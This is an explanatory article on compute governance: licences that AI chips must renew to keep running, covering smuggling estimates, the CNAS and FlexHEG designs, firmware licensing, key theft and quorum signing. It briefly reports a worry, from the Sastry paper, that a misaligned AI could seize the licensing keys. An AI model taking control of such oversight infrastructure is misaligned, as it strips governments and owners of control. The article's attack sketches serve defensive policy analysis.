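# Remote enforcement on AI chips through renewable signed licences

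## How a chip can be made to need renewed permission

Remote enforcement on AI chips is a proposed way of applying rules to a chip after its maker has sold it. AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. A protected part of the chip would need a new licence at intervals, and without one the chip would stop or slow down. Each licence would be a short, cryptographically signed message that lets one particular chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, and Intel already sell hardware with commercial licence limits. Researchers have worked out several designs for AI chips, but no AI chip known to be on sale enforces export rules this way.

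Most interest in the idea comes from American export controls. The US Department of Commerce has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. An exporter needs an export licence to ship a controlled chip, but this is a government permit, not a signed message to the chip. The permit binds the buyer at the time of sale. It has no effect on the hardware, which works equally well in any country, and the seller cannot switch the chip off if it is moved.

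### Chips that move after the sale

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the machines, and to take part in inspections. Local salespeople at Nvidia and the American server maker Supermicro often do the checking, although they have an incentive to sell, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case set out dummy servers for the inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Inside China, where US law does not apply, local vendors can sell the chips openly. By then, the manufacturer may be several transactions removed from the sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges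 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. The most recent estimate with a published method is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one, and the median corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

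Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of totals. It ran the simulation in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege left the legitimate supply chain, lowers that figure to account for false or inflated allegations, and then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The first gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than might be expected given that Epoch AI gave the first estimate more weight, because both distributions have long right tails and averaging random draws from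 skewed distributions pushes the median up.

Two parts of this estimate are doubtful. The detection rate is mostly a guess, which Epoch AI based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median is 25% and its range is 10% to 80%, though a footnote in the same report puts the top at 60%. The estimate changes eightfold across the wider range. Also, nearly nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but state outright in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China.

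The other big case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI's simulation allows the Megaspeed contribution to be zero, so the dispute doesn't invalidate the estimate, but it does mean the documented base could be nearer 170,000 than 282,000.

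Other figures support this only weakly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its vendor model from that work, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Customs data are a better cross-check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. SemiAnalysis has a newer and higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million chips of a recent model or 2.1 million of an older one, but SemiAnalysis has published neither a chip count nor a range. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works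 from public records, traced only 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, but said its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Nvidia rejects this account. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson called diversion "a drop in the bucket", at less than half of one percent in recent court cases. But court cases include only smuggling that was caught and prosecuted. The dispute is over how much goes undetected, and even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is a lot of hardware.

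Chinese companies also gain access to restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad, which has generally been legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A licence scheme that targeted only chips in forbidden places would not affect the rented ones.

The US government has so far responded by tightening controls at the point of shipment. A November 2026 rule, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, adds export licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for very large data centres. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had already argued that far-reaching controls hurt American chip firms, risk alienating partner countries and are hard to enforce. The case for chips that can stop working in the wrong hands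 is that they would give governments less reason to restrict whole regions.

### The licence cycle

CNAS compares the arrangement to the product keys that unlock proprietary software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls it offline licensing. The designs differ considerably in detail but share the same basic cycle.

To request renewed permission, a security co-processor (a small protected processor on or beside the AI chip) writes and signs a message containing the chip's identity and the version of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip. A public-key signature relies on two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which makes signatures and which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which can only check them and which anyone may have. If someone alters a single character of the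 signed message, the check fails.

Attestation is a signed report by a chip about its own identity and firmware. The chip signs with a private key that the manufacturer installed, so a dummy server could not produce the report, whatever its labels. Attestation on its own does not establish where the chip is, because a smuggler could relay the request for a report through an office in Singapore and the signature would still be valid.

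The request also contains a nonce, a new number that the chip generates and uses only once. The issuer copies the nonce into the licence, and the chip accepts the licence only if the numbers match. Without this step, the chip's holder could keep reusing an old licence.

The issuer then looks up the chip and decides whether to renew its licence. The issuer is the body that holds the signing key, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer, or perhaps a group of states. Cryptography doesn't help with this decision, because the issuer has to learn that a chip has been diverted from another source, such as sales records, inspections or some check on location. CNAS acknowledges that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track ownership and, where required, some form of inspection. A licence scheme therefore lets the issuer act on diverted chips only after it has found them by other means.

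If the issuer agrees, it writes a licence and signs it. In symbols, the licence is a message L = (d, n, a), where d is the identity of the chip, n is the nonce and a is the allowance of time or work. The issuer computes a signature s from L with its private key and sends both. The chip, which has held the issuer's public key since manufacture, then runs its check:

- s is a valid signature on L;
- d is the chip's own identity, so that one licence cannot serve a thousand chips;
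- n is the nonce from its latest request.

The signed licence could arrive over the internet or on a memory stick, because the chip checks the licence's contents and not how it was delivered. A data centre with no outside connection could therefore still take part.

The licence check is carried out by firmware, which the chip's holder would want to replace. Secure boot guards against this with a small piece of code fixed in the chip, which runs first at start-up and loads the firmware only if the manufacturer's signature on it is valid. Older firmware also has a valid signature, even if someone has since found a security flaw in it. Rollback protection therefore adds a counter that only goes up. An update raises the count, and the chip will not load any version below it. In the CNAS proposal, the co-processor would also block a chip whose firmware was out of date, forcing users to install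 the patch.

Once the licence has passed the check, the chip runs and a meter uses up the allowance, which might be counted in days or operations. Both are hard to measure reliably because the holder controls the chip's power supply and surroundings, and will try to slow the clock or reset the count. O'Gara and colleagues list secure meters, real-time clocks, counters that cannot go backwards and a secure power source among the components that such mechanisms may need. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or throttles (deliberately runs at reduced speed) until its licence is renewed.

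Suppose, for example, that licences last 30 days and a chip disappears from a warehouse in Malaysia on day 10. If the issuer learns of the disappearance on day 25, it declines the next renewal and the chip stops on day 30. If the issuer learns only on day 35, it has already signed the second licence, and the chip runs until day 60. If the issuer never learns, the chip runs for as long as somebody keeps passing on its renewal requests.

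### Why the designs rely on a missing message

Whoever holds a missing chip can block the more obvious kind of kill switch, an "off" command sent to a receiver built into every chip. They can unplug the network cable, filter the traffic, or put the racks in a shielded room. The issuer may never find out whether the command arrived, because a chip that has shut down looks much the same from outside as one behind a good firewall.

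A chip that needs renewed licences shuts off by default when approval stops arriving. This makes it a dead man's switch, like the pedal in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. The issuer revokes a chip's permission by not renewing its licence. Shutdown requires no signal that the holder could block, so disconnecting or shielding the chip only stops it from receiving its next licence.

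The holder could still try to forge a licence or attack the chip itself. Forging a licence means stealing the issuer's private key or breaking the signature scheme, and breaking the scheme is close to hopeless with modern cryptography. Attacking the chip is more promising, because the holder of a smuggled chip can work on it unobserved and without a deadline, and can ruin several chips while learning how to defeat the meter or bypass the check. CNAS says that commercial versions of these security features are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that they would need hardening before anyone relied on them for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues think the attackers to plan for may include states.

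The design has drawbacks even when nobody attacks it. A chip cannot detect whether a missing licence was refused, lost, or never signed because the issuer's servers were down. Every honest owner would depend on a steady supply of messages from the issuer. Shorter licences would give smugglers less time, but they would also leave honest owners less time to fix a fault. The scheme would not by itself cover the chips already smuggled into China, which run without any such check.

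### Remote enforcement in the policy literature

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because it is physical, so a government can keep it from people, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. The paper describes ways to use hardware to see what AI developers are doing, steer resources and enforce rules. It lists "hardware-based remote enforcement" as one way to enforce rules, alongside limits on how many chips can connect to one another and schemes that require several parties to agree before a risky training run goes ahead.

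Their description closely matches the cycle. A co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate, and the authorities can use firmware updates to change the rules for using the chip. If the certificate expires, the chip stops working or loses performance. The aim is broader than catching smugglers, since the same mechanism could in principle enforce rules on what people do with chips they bought legally.

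Sastry and colleagues consider this mechanism speculative and unproven, and they warn that attackers, or a misaligned AI (a system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend), could seize it. Anyone who gained control of the key that renews the licences could halt a country's AI chips, or keep renewing licences for chips that should have stopped. Sastry and colleagues also say that they disagree considerably among themselves about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Their general safeguards include exempting small-scale computing and using such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

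These worries and the smuggling cases raise three questions about any scheme of this type, whether proposed or built. The first is whom everyone else has to trust. That includes at least whoever holds the signing key, and usually also the manufacturer that writes the firmware and whoever supplies the evidence about where chips have gone. The second is what a determined holder can do with the chip in hand and plenty of time and money. The third is what happens to a compliant user when something fails. Such a failure could be large. In the Megaspeed case, if an issuer had stopped renewing licences for the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find, it would have withdrawn permission from tens of thousands of chips that, if Nvidia's later count is right, had never gone missing.

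## A licence-checking co-processor: the CNAS design and FlexHEG

Anyone who wants to defeat the licence check will start with the hardware that runs it. In a January 2024 CNAS report written with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting the check in a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data centre AI chip. FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", would go further by sealing the whole chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Both designs are mainly proposals. Aarne worked on both, so FlexHEG is more a development of the CNAS idea than independent support for it.

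### From power-on to a running chip

CNAS offers the module as a sketch of an architecture, not a finished circuit. Start-up would go roughly as follows:

1. The power comes on. The AI chip's computing cores stay blocked while the security module starts.
2. The module checks the firmware's signature and version, and keeps the cores blocked until both are in order.
3. On a chip that needs a licence, the module checks that it has a valid one for that particular chip.
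4. If everything is in order, the module releases the cores. It blocks them again if the licence runs out.

The firmware check has to come first, or an attacker could load altered firmware that treats any licence as valid.

CNAS wants the module on all such chips but the licence only "where applicable", so a chip in a Texas data centre might never need a licence. Governments could also require the hardware now and leave the licensing unused until they see a need for it, which could save years in a crisis. But this also gives buyers reason to be suspicious, because a chip that runs without a licence today might need one after its next firmware update. A similar fear of hidden controls led China to challenge Nvidia over its H20 chip in 2025.

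CNAS gives two examples of when an issuer might withhold a licence. In one, the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export control agreement. In the other, the user refuses to take part in legally required verification, such as proving how much computation went into training a model. The second case could affect owners who bought their chips legally.

Much of the technology is already in use. CNAS points to iPhones, which block unauthorised applications, and to Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A follow-up that December, CNAS (2024), gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a reliable security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. These products show that a small module can control which firmware a chip runs across very large numbers of devices. They are weaker evidence for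 licensing, because iPhone owners mostly benefit from the Secure Enclave, which helps to deter theft, whereas the holder of a diverted AI chip has a strong incentive to destroy the module and may have a laboratory in which to do it.

### Three kinds of opponent

CNAS uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. It distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the protection a chip needs depends on which setting it ends up in.

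In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip's holder has little to gain from an attack or a lot to lose. A cloud company in a country with working courts is a plausible example. Chips' existing security features, plus a licence check added in firmware, might be enough in this setting. CNAS suggests using this firmware version early on, as an extra precaution for exports that governments already plan to allow.

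A covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Tamper-evident hardware may be enough against one, because physical interference leaves a permanent trace for an inspector to find. CNAS considers this a promising and fairly feasible next step, as long as someone can inspect the hardware occasionally.

Evidence of tampering doesn't deter an overt adversary, who doesn't care about being discovered, so the hardware has to keep the attacker out or make itself unusable before they succeed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) likewise proposes tamper evidence against covert adversaries and permanent disablement against overt ones.

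A smuggled chip belongs in the openly adversarial setting, even if the smuggler was discreet, because no inspector will visit the data centre where it ends up. Tamper evidence is useful while a known owner keeps chips at a declared address. Once the chips are gone, an inspector there can see that they are missing but can't check them for tampering. Export enforcement therefore needs the strongest of the three kinds of protection, which is also the furthest from being ready.

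CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months of concentrated work, or up to 4 years. This covers development only. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) attributes to CNAS an estimate of 4 more years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, allowing 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models.

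Both estimates count from when the manufacturers begin serious work. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but even their shortest estimate, counted from their report's publication in April 2025, ends in December 2028. This is one reason they spend so much of the report on parts that could be added to existing chips. The estimates may also be too short for export control, since a chip too old to train the most advanced models can still do a lot of other work.

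To give the firms a reason to start, CNAS proposes that the US Department of Commerce offer them "advance export market commitments", binding promises of easier access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. For lower-risk customers in China, for example, the government could relax its policy of normally refusing export permits. This would cost no public money. CNAS also proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips, which seems a cheap way to learn how far those chips are from withstanding an adversary who attacks openly.

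### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG began with David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. He imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules on their own, without reporting to anyone. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in August 2024. By April 2025, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they had concluded that key parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, at least at first. Among their reasons were that a chip cannot detect malicious intent and that nobody could justify fully trusting a new device before it had been widely used.

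A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It has access to the data and instructions going in and out, and can encrypt and sign whatever leaves. The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share one tamper-proof enclosure.

To detect attacks on the enclosure, Petrie and Aarne describe a fine conductive mesh embedded around the hardware, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors would react to lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps all the sensors working when the power is off, because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the machine.

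When the sensors detect a breach, the system wipes its secrets, including the private key with which the chip signs statements about itself. The chip can then no longer make a convincing request for a licence. But an attacker who has already cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit no longer needs a licence. To enforce limits on future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore say that tampering should also disable the chip permanently. They suggest three ways to do this:

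- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical components. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of microscopic antifuses, which make a permanent connection when a high voltage reaches them, could ruin the chip's configuration. The designers would have to build them in from the start.
- A reactive material on the surface of the chip could burn out its components. This is the most experimental of the three.

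Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This matters to honest owners because an issuer that wrongly withholds a licence can send one the next day, but a chip with blown fuses is scrap. The separation doesn't protect owners from false alarms. If one chip in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, a fleet of a million would lose 100 working chips a year. Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare but give no expected rate.

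Licences are one of several things the guarantee processor could enforce. It might require a licence for every computation or only for very large ones. Instead of stopping when a licence expires, the chip could fall back on restrictive rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would be a second dead man's switch, because even a FlexHEG chip that needs no licence would eventually stop if nobody signed its next update.

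### What one hardened point gains and what it risks

Putting all the protection in one place makes the defence simpler. The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the AI chip, and its design can be public without revealing how the AI chip works, so outside experts could realistically check it. It can also treat the AI chip as a black box if it sits directly on the data path, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. Ansari considers enclosures easier to harden than designs that spread security across the chip, because engineers can focus on a single boundary.

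However, this boundary is a single point of failure. An attacker who gets through it once gains control of everything inside, and what they learn will help them attack identical devices. Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead spreads the check over thousands of small blocks. The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure for honest owners, because a fault in it can stop a working AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the results of several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, but acknowledge that this could make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

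The best evidence of how strong the enclosure could be comes from the small, heavily protected processors that banks and others use for cryptography. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they cannot estimate what this would cost per device.

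The unknown cost of opening each chip matters more than whether an attack is possible. If each chip takes a specialist team a month, smuggling becomes unprofitable even though every chip can be broken. But if the first success produces a method that a technician can repeat in an hour, the enclosure provides very little protection. Ansari expects physical attacks to scale badly, since probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state. He worries more about someone inserting a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the techniques for detecting such interference and found that none was sufficient by itself.

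An AI chip is also much harder to enclose than a banking processor. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the same boundary that keeps intruders out. Air cooling needs openings, and liquid cooling needs either pipes through the wall or a heat exchanger built into it. A larger enclosure around a whole tray or rack would be quicker to develop, but one breach would expose many chips. Engineers also could not safely open the enclosure to replace a failed part, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start.

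The effect on performance is largely unknown. Ansari calls the cost of routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed. This is slightly too strong, since Petrie and Aarne do make a rough estimate of one part of it, the work of encrypting the traffic. They assume about 75 operations for each byte and compare the total with what an Nvidia H100 can do:

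share of computing power = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

The result depends on which traffic the guarantee processor encrypts. The ordinary connection to the rest of the server and the wider network carries about 128 billion bytes per second, which gives 0.5%. The fast links between neighbouring chips carry 900 billion, or about 3%. Traffic between the chip and its own memory runs at 3,000 billion, or about 11%. (The formula printed for the first case repeats the memory figure by mistake, but 0.5% is right for 128 billion.)

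Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if a regulation required it. By that standard, the first option looks affordable, the second is borderline, and the third would need strong political backing. The estimate covers only the arithmetic, and dedicated circuits could reduce it. It leaves out delay, which matters when thousands of chips constantly wait for each other's results. Petrie and Aarne note that the H100's existing encryption already adds some delay. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a complete guarantee processor working on an AI chip.

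Most of this cost comes from monitoring the traffic, which makes the guarantee processor harder to bypass and lets it verify what the chip is doing. The licence itself adds very little, because checking one signature a month takes a tiny fraction of a second. A government that wanted only to stop smuggled chips might not need the monitoring, but it would need another way to tie the licence check to the computing cores.

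### Keeping the issuer's keys safe

This hardware protects the chip from its holder, but it does not protect the issuer's private key. Stealing the key would be far more useful to an attacker than breaking into one enclosure, because the thief could write valid licences for any chip with the matching public key, including chips the issuer had already cut off. The issuer might not notice for months, because the chips whose licences it had refused to renew would be out of contact anyway.

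After discovering the theft, the manufacturer could send out firmware with a new public key. Honest owners would install it, but someone with a smuggled chip would refuse, and with forged licences they would never need to contact the issuer again. If FlexHEG's compulsory updates were signed with a different key, a chip with forged licences would stop at its next update deadline, at most three months away in the example above. If the designers had fixed the public key in read-only memory, even honest owners could not replace it.

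The firmware key is even more valuable than the licence key, because whoever holds it can sign firmware that skips the licence check or refuses every licence. Petrie and Aarne want updates to need approval from enough stakeholders on a list chosen in advance, but they also allow an update to change the rules for accepting later ones. The buyer of a FlexHEG chip would have to trust the people who control its firmware at least as much as the people who issue its licences.

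The issuer could also lose its key through a fire, a mistake or deliberate sabotage. Chips would then run only until their current licences expired. If licences lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly over the month, a thirtieth of the chips would stop each day, and none would be running after 30 days. Backups would prevent this, but each one is another copy for someone to steal. The manufacturer could instead build a second public key into every chip and keep the matching private key offline in another city. That would protect against a fire, but a thief could use the reserve key just as well as the main one.

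The usual way to protect such a key is a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer that creates the key, stores it, and signs messages without releasing it. The HSM sits in the issuer's building and is unrelated to the CNAS security module on the chip. HSMs resist physical attack and log their use. But certification covers only the threats addressed in the standard, and an attacker could alter an HSM's own firmware.

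An HSM makes the key very hard to copy, but it will sign whatever an authorised operator submits. A corrupt employee could therefore renew licences for a smuggler without seeing the key. The issuer could require two operators for each batch of signatures, limit how many licences the HSM signs in a day, and store the logs where the operators cannot change them. An insider could also remove a competitor's chips from the renewal list. This would leave no false licence for an auditor to find, so it would be discovered only if the owner complained and somebody took the complaint seriously.

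Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips were split into 100 equal batches, a thief who stole one key would gain control of the licences for 10,000 chips.

Batches change how losses are distributed, but not the average loss. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given period, the expected number of exposed chips is B × 0.01 × N/B = 0.01N, or 10,000 chips, whatever the number of batches. With one key, there is a 1% chance of losing control of all million chips. With 100 keys, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of losing at least one batch, but almost no chance of losing every batch.

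This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which would be badly wrong if all 100 keys sat in the same HSM. It also assumes that chips in an exposed batch are no more likely than others to reach a smuggler. Smugglers would look for, and pay extra for, chips whose licences they could forge.

### Dividing the power to sign

Quorum signing divides the issuer's power among several key holders. Each chip stores every holder's public key and accepts a licence only if at least k holders have signed it. If k is at least 2, a thief with one key cannot issue a valid licence. But the same rule determines how few holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

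Forging a licence takes k signatures, so an attacker has to steal, bribe or persuade k holders. Blocking a licence means leaving fewer than k holders who are willing to sign. If b holders refuse, n − b remain, and the licence fails when n − b is less than k. The smallest number of refusals that achieves this is b = n − k + 1. Adding the two thresholds gives

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

The sum does not depend on k. With a fixed number of holders, each extra signature that makes forgery harder also makes it easier for a few holders to shut the chips down. With five holders, the choices are:

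| Signatures required | Holders needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

According to Ansari, the FlexHEG proposal would require all or a majority of a defined set of governments to approve operating licences. With five governments, that means 5 of 5 (the last row) or 3 of 5 (the middle row). Under 3 of 5, three governments would have to collude to keep a smuggler's chips running, and three would have to refuse approval before an honest owner's chips stopped. Under 5 of 5, all five would have to collude to forge a licence, but any one government could stop every chip in the scheme by failing to approve licences.

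A lost key or a crashed server has the same effect as a refusal. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being unavailable when a licence is due, a renewal that needs all five signatures fails about one time in twenty, while one that needs any three of the five fails about once in 100,000. Longer grace periods would give holders more time to recover, but would also help smugglers. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an unsolved problem of multiparty control, along with key management and the choice of signatories.

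More holders would make it harder both to forge a licence and to block one. A 5-of-9 rule requires five holders to do either, compared with three under a 3-of-5 rule. But this helps only if the holders are independent. If two of five governments always act together, they need only one more to forge or block a licence under a 3-of-5 rule. Nine holders who all use the same model of HSM may share the same security flaw.

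Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state can use the chips for its own political ends. This works well for new rules, because one state's veto keeps the old rules in force and protects owners from new restrictions. It works much less well for licences, because one state can also veto a renewal, and the chip stops when its licence runs out. Compulsory firmware updates have the same weakness, since a state that blocks the next update can stop the chips at the deadline.

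With a million chips and monthly licences, each government would have to consider 12 million renewals a year. Officials could not examine them individually, so they would approve long lists prepared by software. If five governments signed the same list from the same database, a false entry in the database would get past all of them, so the five signatures would offer less protection than they appear to.

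Countries that jointly controlled licences could use them not only against smuggling but also to enforce an agreed pause in training very powerful AI models, by withholding or restricting licences for their own chips as well as anyone else's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the technical tools for such a "Compute Pause Button". Aarne and Petrie (2025) see international governance as the area where FlexHEG has its most distinctive advantages, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The hardware and signatures would be the same as for export control. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to manufacture advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors.

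### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. He rates the co-processor with a renewable certificate as near-term if it only has to build on security features that manufacturers already sell. If it has to resist a state that physically possesses the chip, he rates it as requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He gives remote disablement the same technical rating but calls it politically speculative. He rates control of training runs by several key holders as speculative outright.

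These ratings come from a literature review, not hardware tests, so Ansari's view of FlexHEG rests largely on what its designers wrote. They are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible" but expect early versions to compromise on security. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. The political rating is harder to interpret because he adapted his scale from one that engineers use for the maturity of technology, and diplomatic agreements have no prototype stage. The rating is best read as his judgement that nobody has yet shown how states could be brought to accept such a system.

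Ansari's reason is sovereignty. Whoever can disable a country's chips has power over everything that runs on them, and at present that power would belong to the few states that dominate chip production, above all the United States. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Dividing the keys among several governments might make the arrangement more acceptable, but he finds that nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

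Petrie and colleagues share some of these doubts. They accept that states could see binding international rules on their chips as a violation of sovereignty, and that such rules might be less stable than an agreement based mainly on verification. They think early devices would probably stay closest to the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea if they only verified claims, perhaps with commitments that owners chose to make, and had no forced updates. That version would be easier for an importing country to accept, but it could not stop a smuggled chip.

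## Licensing by firmware update on existing chips

The CNAS module and the FlexHEG enclosure both need new hardware, which would take years to reach most data centres. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a design that a manufacturer could introduce sooner by changing only the firmware. It would work on any chip that has secure boot, rollback protection, and a little memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for an attacker to change. Petrie considers these features relatively common, and Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

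Petrie, who later helped design FlexHEG, saw firmware licensing as a stopgap. The manufacturer would send the update to chips already in use and load it onto new ones at the factory. Chips with stronger hardware would follow in two to four years and use the same licences and approval process, so governments could have that process running before the new chips arrived. Petrie did not build the design, which he calls a "somewhat opinionated best guess".

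### What a licence contains

Each licence is a small file with four parts:

- the device ID of the one chip it is for;
- a licence number, which goes up with each new licence;
- the allowance, in clock cycles;
- the issuer's signature on the other three.

Petrie's main version uses the licence number instead of a nonce to prevent licences from being reused, so the issuer can write them without waiting for a request from the chip. The owner of an isolated data centre could apply by emailing the issuer a list of device IDs.

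A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write rules about. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory. Some of these would reveal more about what the chip is doing, such as whether it is exchanging data with many others in a large training run. That information isn't necessary for Petrie's licence, which only has to switch the chip on or off.

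### From start-up to an empty meter

The chip would go through these steps:

1. The power comes on, and secure boot checks the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the device ID matches, the number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used, the allowance is reasonable (a negative number would fail, for example), and the signature is valid.
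3. If it finds no such licence, the chip displays an error, asks for more licences and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to the meter.
5. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

Ideally the memory would hold several licences, so that the chip could move from one to the next without interrupting its work.

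The firmware contains the public key for checking the signature. An owner cannot replace this key, but the manufacturer can by releasing an update. Petrie thinks the manufacturer should not decide who gets a licence, since it would want to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He would let it distribute licences that a regulator had already approved.

When the power goes off, the chip loses any licensed use remaining on its meter. Saving the balance would require memory that the firmware can rewrite continually but the owner can't write to. Otherwise the owner could copy the balance while it was high and restore it later. The loss is not very serious for an honest owner, because the issuer only has to sign a replacement licence. But the chip also has to record each replacement as used, and it may have very little room for these records.

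### How long 10¹⁵ cycles lasts

The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

That clock rate is near the top of the H100's range. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the card, gives a base rate of 1,080 MHz, at which the licence would last 10.7 days, and a maximum "boost" rate of 1,785 MHz, at which it would last 6.5 days (Nvidia, 2024). For the H100 PCIe, Nvidia gives rates of 1,125 MHz (10.3 days) and 1,755 MHz (6.6 days).

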